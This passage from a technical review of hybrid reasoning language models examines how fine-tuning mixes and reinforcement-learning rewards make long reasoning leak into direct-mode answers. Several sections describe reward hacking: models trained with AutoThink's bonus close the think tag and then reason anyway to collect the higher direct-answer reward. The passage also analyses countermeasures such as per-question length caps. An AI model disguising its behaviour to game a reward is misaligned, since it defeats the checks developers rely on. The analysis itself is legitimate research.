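| 40,000 | 5:4 | 18,000 | 1,438 | 2,584 | 22,000 | 19.3 |
| 80,000 | 2:1 | 27,000 | 1,121 | 2,233 | 53,000 | 31.3 |
| 80,000 | 5:4 | 36,000 | 1,086 | 2,086 | 44,000 | 27.7 |
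| 80,000 | 1:2 | 53,000 | 761 | 1,593 | 27,000 | 25.0 |
| 140,000 | 5:4 | 62,000 | 776 | 1,293 | 78,000 | 36.0 |
| 80,000 | 1:4 | 64,000 | 789 | 1,453 | 16,000 | 20.6 |

Data size and the share of direct examples seem to act as a single factor, the number of direct examples. As that number grows, direct answers get shorter, and on MATH500 they level off after about 50,000 examples. The amount of thinking data seems to matter little. The runs in the last two rows have almost the same number of direct examples and give direct answers of about equal length on MATH500, even though one run had nearly five times as much thinking data. Llama's direct answers on MATH500 follow almost the same order, over a narrower range of 1,118 to 781 tokens.

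Accuracy in thinking mode depends on the number of thinking examples. When the ratio of thinking to direct examples went from 2:1 to 1:4, Qwen's thinking accuracy on AIME24 fell from 31 to 21 percent, and Llama's on MATH500 fell from 78 to 70 percent. Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe thinking mode as largely unaffected and recommend a moderate increase in the share of direct data. The total number of examples was fixed, so each added direct example replaced a thinking one. Adding direct examples without removing thinking ones might avoid most of the loss in thinking accuracy.

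A smaller experiment suggests that adding direct examples would not prevent all of the contamination. In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, already a hybrid model, on 1,500 thinking examples and between 375 and 6,000 direct examples. Direct answers to grade-school problems averaged 363 tokens with the fewest direct examples and 262 with the most. Accuracy in thinking mode on harder problems also fell, from 22.4 percent with the fewest direct examples to 19.9 percent with the most, although the thinking data had not changed.

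The loss is small, and the setup may have distorted it. The researchers trained only a small set of added weights and cut training sequences off at 5,120 tokens, which may have removed the ends of many reasoning traces. They also chose the harder problems from a set that a 72-billion-parameter model almost always solves. A score of about 20 percent on such problems suggests that many responses were cut short as well.

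Developers have not agreed on a ratio of reasoning data to direct data. Microsoft trained Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, a model that handles images, on 20 percent reasoning data and 80 percent direct data. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that this split may not suit every use and calls the ideal balance an open research problem. It also warns that the boundary between the modes can be imprecise, because the model learns it implicitly from the data. The reasoning examples covered subjects such as mathematics and science, while the direct ones covered tasks such as captioning and reading text in images. A model trained this way can learn to choose a mode partly from the kind of task, not only from the marker in the prompt.

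### The same questions or different ones

A training set can include each question twice, once with a long response and once with a direct one, or it can use different questions for each mode. Wang and colleagues recommend different questions. These are their results for Qwen's direct answers on MATH500:

| Training examples | Tokens, same questions | Tokens, different questions | Accuracy, same questions (%) | Accuracy, different questions (%) |
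|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 | 1,598 | 60.1 | 54.3 |
| 40,000 | 1,438 | 943 | 62.1 | 61.8 |
| 80,000 | 1,086 | 885 | 63.2 | 56.1 |

Using different questions gave shorter answers at every size. Direct mode lost 6 to 7 points of accuracy in the top and bottom rows, so Wang and colleagues' description of the accuracy as comparable is true only of the middle row. The choice made almost no difference for Llama, whose answers on MATH500 changed in length by less than 5 percent, in either direction, and became slightly more accurate.

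Even for Qwen, the cause is unclear. When each question appears only once, a training set of the same size contains about twice as many distinct questions. That variety could help the model regardless of how the questions are divided between the modes. Thinking mode also improved, by about 5 points on AIME24 at each of the three sizes, which fits this explanation. Separating the two effects would require keeping both the number of distinct questions and the number of examples constant.

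There is also a good argument for using the same questions. If a model sees one question with two kinds of response, only the mode marker indicates which to write. If the questions differ, the model can partly rely on the question instead of the marker. The developers of A.X K1, an earlier model in the same series as A.X K2, fine-tuned it on identical prompts with both long and concise responses. They had first merged the weights of a reasoning model and a standard assistant, so their choice does not contradict the results for Qwen. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes the usual recipe for combining modes as "highly sensitive", particularly to the mixing ratio, and reports that developers often need repeated rounds of training and testing to find one that works.

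### Thinking data first

The last factor is the order of training. Wang and colleagues compared two schedules. In the first, the model trains on a mixture of both kinds of data from the start. In the second, which resembles the schedule of the larger Qwen3 models, it trains on thinking data alone and then on the mixture. The table gives Qwen's direct-mode results on MATH500.

| Training examples | Tokens, mixed | Tokens, two-phase | Accuracy, mixed (%) | Accuracy, two-phase (%) |
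|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,214 | 871 | 60.1 | 47.3 |
| 40,000 | 1,438 | 799 | 62.1 | 43.5 |
| 80,000 | 1,086 | 640 | 63.2 | 51.9 |
| 140,000 | 776 | 586 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that the two-phase schedule shortened direct answers at every size and left accuracy in thinking mode almost unchanged. However, with up to 80,000 examples, direct answers lost 11 to 19 points of accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond with 20,000 examples, direct answers shrank from 5,503 tokens to 1,404, and their accuracy fell from 39.5 to 26.7 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

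With 140,000 examples, the two-phase schedule no longer lowered Qwen's direct accuracy on MATH500, but Llama's was still lower, at 50.8 percent compared with 57.7 percent under mixed training. At the two smallest training-set sizes, the schedule also made Llama's direct answers slightly longer. It helped Llama more on GPQA, where, with 140,000 examples, it cut direct answers from 3,353 tokens to 745 while accuracy fell by about 3 points.

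Cao and colleagues also compared training orders, but their thinking-first schedule ended with only direct examples instead of a mixture of both kinds. With equal numbers of thinking and direct examples, this schedule gave the shortest direct answers, at 247 tokens, and the lowest direct accuracy, at 64.0 percent. Interleaved training scored 71.7 percent, and the model had scored 68.3 percent before this training. With four direct examples for every thinking example, the thinking-first schedule had the highest direct accuracy in the experiment, at 73.7 percent. Averaged over all the ratios, the orders differed by less than one point, and Cao and colleagues conclude that the best order depends on the ratio of thinking to direct examples.

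### Do long traces drown out the direct examples?

Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that long traces interfere with learning to answer briefly fits how SFT works. Training corrects a model token by token, and long traces supply most of the tokens even when both modes have the same number of examples. Unless the developers adjusted the weighting, most of each update to the shared weights would train the model to reason at length.

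The two-phase schedule shortens direct answers, possibly because the model already predicts long traces fairly well by the time the direct examples arrive. The traces would then cause smaller corrections to the model, so the direct examples would have more influence.

Wang and colleagues did not test the hypothesis. A simple test would weight the tokens so that both modes contribute equally, without changing the data. If direct answers became shorter, the imbalance would be at least part of the cause. A researcher could also measure whether examples of the two modes push the shared weights in opposite directions. If they do, giving each mode its own parameters, as *Path-Lock Expert* proposes, should help.

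The runs on data size and ratio are evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis, that more thinking data leads to more interference. With about the same number of direct examples, the run with 78,000 thinking examples produced slightly shorter direct answers than the run with 16,000. However, a modest amount of thinking data might be enough to cause all the interference, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that a model can learn the habit from very little. The two runs also differed in the total amount of training, so the comparison is not conclusive.

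### The combined recipe

Wang and colleagues combined some of these findings into a new recipe, with two-phase training and 140,000 examples. They kept the same questions for both modes, despite their own finding, because using each question twice gave a larger training set. They compared the new recipe with an "original" recipe of 80,000 examples that mixed the two modes from the start. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B from a single evaluation, with the untouched Instruct model for reference. The reflection-word counts are totals for direct mode.

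| Questions | Model | Thinking accuracy (%) | Direct accuracy (%) | Direct tokens | Reflection words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Instruct | – | 75.4 | 641 | 0 |
| MATH500 | Original recipe | 85.9 | 63.2 | 1,086 | 5,917 |
| MATH500 | New recipe | 86.8 | 63.6 | 586 | 522 |
| MMLU-STEM | Instruct | – | 66.3 | 427 | 18 |
| MMLU-STEM | Original recipe | 84.7 | 81.0 | 2,014 | 24,653 |
| MMLU-STEM | New recipe | 84.7 | 60.6 | 957 | 4,017 |

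According to the paper's abstract, on MATH500 the new recipe nearly halved the length of direct answers and removed 91 percent of the reflection words, without lowering accuracy in either mode.

The new recipe lowered direct accuracy on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU, from 80.97 to 60.61 percent, below the score of the untouched Instruct model. The abstract does not mention MMLU-STEM. Under the original recipe, direct mode was almost as accurate as thinking mode and used about two-thirds as many tokens, so it was probably still reasoning at length. The new recipe probably removed reasoning that had been helping, though its direct answers were still more than twice as long as the Instruct model's.

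The new recipe changes both the amount of data and the schedule, but on MATH500 their effects can be separated using the earlier runs. More data alone shortened direct answers from 1,086 to 776 tokens without lowering accuracy. The two-phase schedule alone shortened them to 640 tokens but lowered accuracy by 11 points. Together, the two changes shortened them to 586 tokens without that loss. Wang and colleagues do not give a similar breakdown for Qwen on MMLU-STEM, so it is unclear which change caused the 20-point drop there.

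The result holds up better for answer length than for reflection words. In another evaluation of the recipe on MATH500, direct answers averaged 593 tokens, almost the same as before, but the number of reflection words was 1,535 instead of 522. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests with ten random seeds and describe the variance as low, but on AIME24 direct answers averaged 1,222 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,630, which is larger than the mean.

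The recipe also left few reflection words in two other models. In direct mode on MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B used 54 and Phi-4-14B used three. Llama's direct accuracy matched its Instruct version's at about 50 percent, but its accuracy in thinking mode was 80.5 percent, 7 points below a copy trained only on thinking data. Phi-4 kept its accuracy in thinking mode, but its direct answers scored 67.8 percent, compared with 80.0 for the original model. A model can therefore use almost no reflection words in direct mode and still be clearly less accurate there than the original model.

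### Questions outside mathematics

Wang and colleagues also tested the recipe on the full MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each table cell lists the original Instruct model's result first, then the result for the recipe's direct mode.

| Model | MMLU accuracy (%) | MMLU tokens | TruthfulQA accuracy (%) | TruthfulQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.2 → 57.1 | 268 → 1,548 | 69.0 → 56.5 | 17 → 736 |
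| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.3 → 52.1 | 578 → 532 | 49.5 → 41.0 | 9 → 1,257 |
| Phi-4-14B | 70.5 → 65.4 | 933 → 365 | 75.0 → 67.0 | 26 → 159 |

Wang and colleagues say the recipe's direct accuracy is close to that of the Instruct models, which is hard to reconcile with losses of 8 to 12.5 points on TruthfulQA. The only gain, Qwen's on MMLU, is doubtful because the Instruct model's baseline score is strangely low. The same model scored 66 percent on MMLU-STEM, so the scoring may have missed some of its correct answers on the full MMLU.

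On TruthfulQA, all three Instruct models answered in a few words, but direct answers after the recipe were 6 to 137 times as long. Llama's 1,257-token answers contained no reflection words, so researchers who counted only those words would have concluded that the modes were cleanly separated. The extra text may be ordinary explanation or repetition rather than self-checking, and someone would have to read the answers to find out.

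Long reasoning may not have caused all of this damage, since all the training data was mathematics, and any narrow fine-tuning can make a model worse at other tasks. Separating the two causes requires a model fine-tuned only on direct mathematics answers and tested on other tasks. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) included one in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics questions in three ways: SFT on another Qwen3 model's thinking responses, SFT on its direct responses, and reinforcement learning with GRPO. They tested the copies on mathematics and on four tasks that need little reasoning, including IFEval, which measures how well a model follows instructions.

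| Training | Mathematics, average (%) | Non-reasoning tasks, average (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.7 | 45.7 | 69.2 |
| SFT on thinking responses | 49.8 | 21.1 | 42.3 |
| SFT on direct responses | 32.3 | 29.0 | 41.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 53.2 | 70.0 |

SFT on thinking responses lowered scores on the non-reasoning tasks by about 25 points, while SFT on direct responses lowered them by 17, so most of the loss does not require long reasoning. The 8-point difference comes almost entirely from MC-TACO, which tests common sense about time. The two copies did equally badly on IFEval. Fine-tuning on mathematics can therefore damage unrelated abilities even without thinking data, and this could also explain some of the losses in Wang and colleagues' TruthfulQA results.

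The style of long reasoning does spread to unrelated tasks, however. Huan and colleagues asked the trained models to write a resignation email, then checked how highly the base model would have ranked each token in the responses. The fine-tuned model's response contained 158 tokens whose rank had changed, including "Hmm", "Alternatively" and several instances of "Wait". The response from the copy trained with reinforcement learning contained only 14, such as "formally" and the angle brackets specified in the request. Although the counts are not adjusted for length, and a longer response has more chances to contain changed tokens, words such as "Wait" have no obvious use in a resignation email.

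Huan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the source of the training text. SFT trains a model to imitate text that another model wrote, while reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model already produces, so it can improve mathematical performance with fewer changes elsewhere. They found a similar pattern across more than 20 released reasoning models, although those models differ in many other ways. These comparisons don't test the direct mode of a hybrid model. Their reinforcement learning started from a base model with no separate thinking mode, whereas a hybrid can already produce long reasoning, which a reward could strengthen.

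## How reinforcement learning moves reasoning into direct answers

Researchers have seen reinforcement learning move long reasoning into direct answers under two kinds of reward. The first gives correct direct answers a higher reward, to encourage the model to skip thinking on easy questions, but the model can earn that reward by reasoning after it closes the think tag. The second depends only on correctness and doesn't favor direct answers, yet they still gradually become more like thinking-mode output.

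### A bonus for direct answers

Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Think*, introduced AutoThink, which trains a reasoning model to decide for itself whether a question needs a long chain of thought. They started from models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 and has no trained direct mode. When the prompt has an ellipsis after the opening think tag, such a model sometimes closes the tag and answers, and sometimes reasons at length first. Tu and colleagues then trained it with GRPO and these basic rewards:

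| Mode | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Direct | 2 | −1 |

A response counts as direct if it begins with the closing think tag, whatever comes after.

Suppose the model gets a question right 80 percent of the time when it thinks, for an average reward of 0.8. If it answers directly and is right with probability *p*, its average reward is 3*p* − 1, so answering directly gives a higher average reward only when *p* is above 60 percent, as intended. But if the model closes the tag and then reasons just as long as before, it is still right 80 percent of the time and its average reward rises to 1.4. Disguised reasoning gives a higher average reward than thinking inside the tags on any question the model gets right more than half the time.

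AutoThink adjusts these rewards over three stages, but none of the adjustments targets reasoning disguised as a direct answer. The first stage lowers the reward for whichever mode makes up more than half of a batch, so that neither disappears. The second uses the basic rewards unchanged. The third slightly favours shorter correct answers. A correct response one standard deviation longer than the average correct response to the same question loses about 0.05, while the direct label adds 1.

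### Reasoning after the closing tag

*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an AutoThink model solving a contest problem about a walk with a stop at a coffee shop. The model closes the think tag immediately, which marks the response as a direct answer. It then reasons through the problem anyway, using "Wait" and "Alternatively", closes the tag a second time, and gives the correct answer, 204.

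On AIME24, the model from AutoThink's first stage averaged 10,845 tokens in direct answers and 11,976 in answers with thinking. The direct answers were only 9 percent shorter, even though the model chose which questions to answer directly and presumably picked easier ones. Gan and colleagues call this reward hacking and warn that it could make training collapse.

The later stages seem to reduce the problem. Direct answers on AIME24 averaged 7,870 tokens after the second stage and 4,537 after the third. But by the third stage the model answered only 13 percent of its AIME24 attempts directly, down from 23 percent, so the shorter average may partly reflect easier questions. A test by Tu and colleagues avoids this problem because it forces direct mode on every question. These are their AIME24 results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, before training and after all three stages (the two direct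 prompts differ slightly):

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Thinking | 27.5 | 17,322 |
| Original | Direct | 15.8 | 5,793 |
| After AutoThink | Thinking | 35.0 | 9,862 |
| After AutoThink | Direct | 32.7 | 8,668 |

Before training, direct mode cut the length of answers by two-thirds and accuracy by almost half. After training, it saved only 12 percent of the tokens and made little difference to accuracy. The model seems to do nearly as much reasoning in direct mode as it does with thinking turned on.

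The original model's direct answers were already long, at 5,793 tokens, so the bonus did not cause all of the length. Reasoning within direct answers also seems to matter less on easier problems. When the trained model chose to answer directly on the MATH benchmark, its answers averaged 1,592 tokens, and 90 percent were correct. Tu and colleagues found that training made words such as "wait" much rarer in direct answers on this benchmark, though not absent. They list reasoning after the closing tag as a limitation of their method.

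### One length limit for every question

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, used a much smaller bonus. They score a response $y$ to a question $x$ as

$$A(x,y)=\delta\cdot\mathbf{1}[y\text{ is direct}]+R(x,y)-\bar R_{\text{ref}}(x)$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar R_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model's average accuracy on the question, and the bonus $\delta$ is normally 0.05. Training therefore favours direct mode only where it costs less than 5 percentage points of accuracy. Because the original model almost never closes the think tag at once, Zhang and colleagues force half of the training responses to start that way.

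In tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers became 53 percent shorter on average, and accuracy rose by 2.4 points. The model answered 87 percent of grade-school problems directly, but only 40 percent of AIME 2024 problems. Even with no bonus, it answered half of the MATH500 problems directly.

Keeping the bonus small weakens the incentive to disguise reasoning but does not remove it. If the model reasons equally well on either side of the tag, it still gains 0.05 by closing the tag first. According to Gan and colleagues, AdaptThink therefore also applies the same length limit to direct answers on all questions.

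They argue that no single token cap can separate disguised reasoning from direct answers. A model could explore, doubt and recheck the sum 1 + 1 and still use fewer tokens than a plain solution to an AIME problem. Suppose the rambling answer takes 400 tokens and the plain solution takes 1,000. Training with a cap of 300 would penalise honest direct answers to the AIME problem, while a cap of 1,500 would miss the disguised reasoning on the sum.

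Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the problem and looked for words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in the answers their models chose to give directly. They compared these answers with the original model's direct answers to the same questions, and with the solutions that followed the closing thinking tag in its thinking responses.

| Text | 1.5B: with thinking words (%) | 1.5B: tokens | 7B: with thinking words (%) | 7B: tokens |
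|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution part, original model | 9.5 | 1,799 | 0.7 | 321 |
| Direct answer, original model | 8.2 | 665 | 0.9 | 341 |
| Direct answer, AdaptThink | 7.9 | 826 | 4.2 | 426 |

Training barely changed the smaller model's rate, but the larger model's rose more than fourfold, from a very low base. Zhang and colleagues describe the increase as slight. For developers who want to eliminate thinking from direct answers, they suggest giving no reward to answers that contain it.

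Gan and colleagues report worse results. In their tests, the 1.5-billion-parameter AdaptThink model averaged 4,076 tokens per direct answer on AIME24, and thinking words were markedly more common than with their own method. The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. AdaptThink uses direct mode mostly on grade-school and high-school problems, so those probably make up most of Zhang and colleagues' check. Gan and colleagues excluded both sets as too easy.

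### A separate limit for each question

Gan and colleagues set the length cap separately for each question, using the model's own thinking responses. After the closing thinking tag, a reasoning model normally writes a clean solution for the user. They reason that a truly direct answer should be about as long as that solution, because both show the working without the exploration.

For each question, the model first writes several responses, some thinking and some direct. Training then takes the thinking responses, counts the tokens after the closing tag in each, averages the counts and doubles the result:

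$$L_x=\omega\cdot\frac{1}{|T_x|}\sum_{y\in T_x}h(y),\qquad \omega=2$$

Here $T_x$ is the set of thinking responses to question $x$, and $h(y)$ is the length of the solution part of response $y$. The cap is twice the average so that training doesn't penalise a genuinely direct answer for being slightly longer than usual. If every response to a question is direct, the cap is 1,000 tokens.

A thinking response gets a reward of 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, as in AutoThink. A direct response within the cap gets 2 if correct and −1 if wrong. A direct response over the cap gets −2 even if correct, so reasoning disguised as a direct answer is penalized more than a wrong direct answer within the cap.

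In one of the paper's examples, the model must write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction *m*/*n* and find *m* + *n*. The fraction is 109/33, so the answer is 142. The original model used 1,342 tokens for thinking and 479 for its solution. Gan and colleagues' trained model answered directly in 579 tokens. If the average solution in a group's thinking responses is also 479 tokens, the cap is 958, and the direct answer is well within it.

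The table places this answer in an invented group of five responses. In the last response, all 1,821 tokens of the original model's text come after the closing tag. The "relative" columns show each reward minus the group's average, as in GRPO, but without dividing by the standard deviation.

| Response | Reward, no cap | Relative, no cap | Reward, cap | Relative, cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, correct | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.6 |
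| Thinking, correct | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | +0.6 |
| Thinking, wrong | 0 | −1.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Direct, correct, 579 tokens | 2 | +0.8 | 2 | +1.6 |
| Direct, correct, 1,821 tokens | 2 | +0.8 | −2 | −2.4 |

Without the cap, training reinforces the disguised reasoning as strongly as the genuine direct answer and makes even correct thinking responses less likely. The cap makes the disguised response by far the worst of the five.

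However, the cap limits only length, so a 579-token answer could include another 379 tokens of "wait, let me check" and still earn the full 2 points.

### How well the per-question cap works

The strongest evidence comes from a run in which Gan and colleagues removed the cap but kept the basic AutoThink rewards. They measured how often direct answers contained thinking words and averaged the rate over three mathematics benchmarks.

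| Training step | Without the cap (%) | With the cap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 0 |
| 300 | 17.9 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 94.2 | 5.1 |

Disguised reasoning was rare at first and nearly universal by step 500, so a developer who stopped checking after 100 steps would have missed it. The run lacks the adjustments from AutoThink's first and third stages, but it shows what the basic rewards lead to.

Gan and colleagues also compared their finished model with released models from other groups, all built on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. One of them, Thinkless, was trained with SFT on about two million examples to set the format of each mode before reinforcement learning. The first two columns of numbers are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

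| Model | Accuracy (%) | Tokens per answer | Direct answers on AIME24 (%) | Tokens per direct answer, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.0 | 12,736 | 0 | – |
| Thinkless | 36.1 | 8,373 | 0 | – |
| AdaptThink | 36.1 | 5,104 | 44.2 | 4,076 |
| AutoThink, stage 3 | 40.0 | 6,352 | 13.3 | 4,537 |
| Per-question cap | 41.0 | 5,893 | 1.7 | 995 |

The model trained with the cap has the highest accuracy and uses less than half as many tokens as the original. On each of the five benchmarks, fewer than 10 percent of its direct answers contain thinking words. Thinkless has an even lower rate, but its SFT set is about 50 times the size of the reinforcement-learning set.

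The model almost never answers AIME24 questions directly, so the low figure of 995 tokens is limited evidence that its direct mode can be both short and usable on hard problems. The cap appears to work partly by sending hard questions back to thinking mode. That suits a system that chooses its own mode, but it would be less useful to someone who needs direct mode on every question. Forcing the trained model to answer directly, as Tu and colleagues did with theirs, would show how it behaves when it can't switch to thinking mode. The 7-billion-parameter version provides somewhat stronger evidence, because it answers 14 percent of AIME24 attempts directly, in 1,552 tokens on average.

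These results also don't show that the cap has to vary by question. The ablation compares a per-question cap with no cap, and AdaptThink differs in its bonus and sampling as well as its cap. In the paper's two worked examples, the original model's solution parts are 479 tokens for the easy fraction and 671 for a hard counting problem that took it over 11,000 tokens of thinking. At twice those lengths, the caps would be 958 and 1,342 tokens, which are not far apart. A fixed cap of about 1,200 tokens might do nearly as well, and a run with one would test this.

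### The assumption behind the cap

The method assumes that the solution part of a thinking response contains no thinking. Gan and colleagues justify this by pointing to the large-scale training that reasoning models have already had. Zhang and colleagues' check supports the assumption for the 7-billion-parameter model, where 0.7 percent of solution parts contained thinking words. The rate was 9.5 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which Gan and colleagues used for most of their experiments.

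The cap is calculated from the length of the solution part, so length matters more here than wording. In Zhang and colleagues' check, the smaller model's solution parts averaged 1,799 tokens, nearly three times as long as its direct answers to the same questions. Doubling that average would give a cap of about 3,600 tokens, enough to hold the 1,342-token chain of thought from the fraction example as well as its solution. A few runaway responses may have raised the average, and the real caps vary by question. But the cap still loosens whenever a model rambles in its solution part.

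The cap could also drift during training, because the model writes the responses that set it. However, training does not directly reward the model for inflating the cap. A thinking response with a long solution part raises the cap for the direct responses in its group, which can only raise the group's average reward and so lower the thinking response's own relative score.

Other methods limit the length of the thinking block but not of the text after it. *SABER* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives each training question a budget based on how long the original model thought about it, and penalises responses whose think block exceeds that budget. It also trains on direct versions of every question, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's direct accuracy on MATH500 rises from 65.1 to 76.3 percent. The paper's tables list the length of all direct answers as zero, so they cannot show whether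 the model learned to answer better without long reasoning or moved some of the reasoning into the answer.

### Training direct mode on correctness alone

Reasoning can move into direct answers even without a bonus for the direct label. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters entirely in direct mode, so the models could not gain reward by choosing a mode. Each response earned 1 if its final answer was correct and −1 if it was wrong.

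The test used 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, with two responses to each. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy in direct mode rose from 0.17 to 0.43 after 67 training steps. Its answers and those of the smaller models also became longer and more reflective. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a trained model's answer was more typical of thinking mode than one of the original model's direct answers, as measured by the original model.

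| Model | Tokens per answer | Reflection words per answer | Think win rate after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2,700 → 7,200 | 1.3 → 13.0 | 94 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 86 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2,500 → 4,700 | 1.2 → 3.3 | 84 |

In the largest model, reflection words rose from about 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000 tokens, so longer answers alone do not explain the increase. In the smallest model, they rose only from about 0.5 to 0.7. Even the largest model remained far from thinking mode, where answers contain roughly seven per 1,000 tokens and accuracy is 0.74.

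The accuracy gain is well outside sampling noise. When Zhu and colleagues sampled both versions of the 8-billion-parameter model again for another experiment, they measured an accuracy of 0.19 before training and 0.41 after. This model's training responses were limited to 8,000 tokens, and late in training up to 14 percent of them reached that limit, so responses might have grown longer if the limit had been higher.

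The training made direct answers more accurate, as the developer intended, so this is not reward hacking in the sense of the AutoThink example. But it also made direct mode slower and more expensive, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would miss. Zhu and colleagues argue, based on experiments on the model's weights, activations and attention, that most of the improvement comes from reasoning the model could already do in thinking mode.

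### Why a reward for correctness favours thinking-like answers

The reward does not depend on style, so Zhu and colleagues looked for a link between style and correctness. They had the original 8-billion-parameter model answer 256 training questions 20 times each in direct mode, and split the 5,120 responses into groups of five for the same question. GRPO's score for each response, called its advantage, is the response's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

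If one of the five responses is correct, the average reward is −0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.89. The correct response gets an advantage of (1 + 0.6) / 0.89 = 1.79, and each wrong one gets −0.45. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The remaining 2,990 responses were in groups with both correct and wrong responses.

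The table shows how thinking-like these responses were. A win rate of 50 percent means that a response is typical of the whole pool.

| Correct responses in the group | Advantage, correct | Advantage, wrong | Win rate, correct (%) | Win rate, wrong (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.79 | −0.45 | 57.8 | 51.9 | 5.9 |
| 2 | +1.10 | −0.73 | 54.3 | 52.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | +0.73 | −1.10 | 46.8 | 45.2 | 1.6 |
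| 4 | +0.45 | −1.79 | 40.5 | 38.0 | 2.5 |

From the top row to the bottom, the questions get easier and the answers less thinking-like. The correct answers with the largest advantages are therefore the most thinking-like ones. This pattern is striking but probably matters little for training. Advantages add up to zero within each group, so a style shared by all five responses to a hard question gets about as much discouragement as encouragement. (The cancellation is only approximate, because longer responses contribute more tokens to the update.)

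The remaining difference, between correct and wrong answers to the same question, is small. Correct answers had win rates 1.6 to 5.9 points higher. When Zhu and colleagues ranked all the responses from least to most thinking-like, correct answers averaged only 3.0 percentile points above wrong ones in the same group. The smallest differences in the table could be noise, though all four are in the same direction.

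Zhu and colleagues tested whether such a weak preference can move the model by taking a single training step from the original weights. They measured the step's effect along the think direction, which is the average difference between the model's internal activations in thinking mode and in direct mode. On their scale, 0 is the original direct mode and 1 is thinking mode. They then repeated the step, weighting the same responses differently.

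| Weights on the responses | Shift toward thinking mode |
|---|---|
| GRPO advantages | +0.0075 |
| Positive advantages only | +0.0072 |
| Negative advantages only | +0.0057 |
| Advantages shuffled within each group | −0.0022 |
| Same positive weight for every response | +0.0006 |

Reinforcing correct answers and discouraging wrong ones each moved the model toward thinking mode. This shift depends on which answers were right. It disappeared in a shuffled control that used the same responses and advantages but assigned the advantages at random within each group, so that a wrong answer could get a correct answer's advantage. It also nearly disappeared when every response had the same weight, so training the model on its own direct answers does not by itself produce the shift.

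The size of the probe's update is also plausible. After 67 training steps, the model had moved 56% of the way toward thinking mode on this scale. About 75 such updates would cover that distance if they all pushed in the same direction, and the training run made roughly 270 updates on smaller batches.

The probe is still weak evidence for the whole process. The shuffled result comes from one random assignment, and its size, 0.0022, is almost a third of the main effect. Repeating the shuffle many times would show how often chance alone produces a shift of 0.0075. The probe also covers only the beginning of training. Repeating it at later checkpoints would show whether the advantage of thinking-like answers over short ones grows or shrinks as the model writes more of them. Zhu and colleagues present the mechanism as a possible cause, which seems appropriate.

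### Penalising visible self-talk

A developer can also penalise the residue itself, as Zhang and colleagues had suggested. Wang and colleagues at Tencent, who built the PatternEval benchmark of image questions, tried this in a method called PatternRL. They first fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model to detect the benchmark's four kinds of failure, using examples that three larger judges had labelled identically. They then used this reward model, PatternRM, to train the direct-only Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B Instruct models with GRPO.

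A correct answer starts with a reward of 1. It loses 0.05 for leaked reasoning, 0.05 for repetition, 0.02 for contradiction and 0.02 for performative reasoning, with the total deduction capped at 0.1. To save computing time, PatternRM checks a random 60 percent of responses. A wrong answer gets 0 whether or not it contains leaked reasoning.

GRPO can magnify these small penalties. Suppose all eight responses to an easy question are correct, and PatternRM finds leaked reasoning in four of them. With a reward for correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from this group. With the penalty, four responses earn 1 and four earn 0.95, and dividing by the small spread turns that gap into advantages of about +0.9 and −0.9. On questions that the model always gets right, training can therefore improve only the style of the answer.

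The table gives direct-mode results on PatternEval, in percent of answers.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | Any failure | Leaked reasoning | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | None | 45.7 | 44.2 | 25.8 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Correctness only | 48.1 | 51.6 | 33.8 | 43.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | PatternRL | 47.3 | 38.5 | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 49.4 | 36.8 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
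| Qwen3-VL-8B | Correctness only | 50.6 | 44.3 | 31.5 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | PatternRL | 50.7 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 15.2 |

Training on correctness alone increased leaked reasoning by about 8 points in both models. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results, although this experiment used a different kind of question and measured leakage with a judge instead of a word count.

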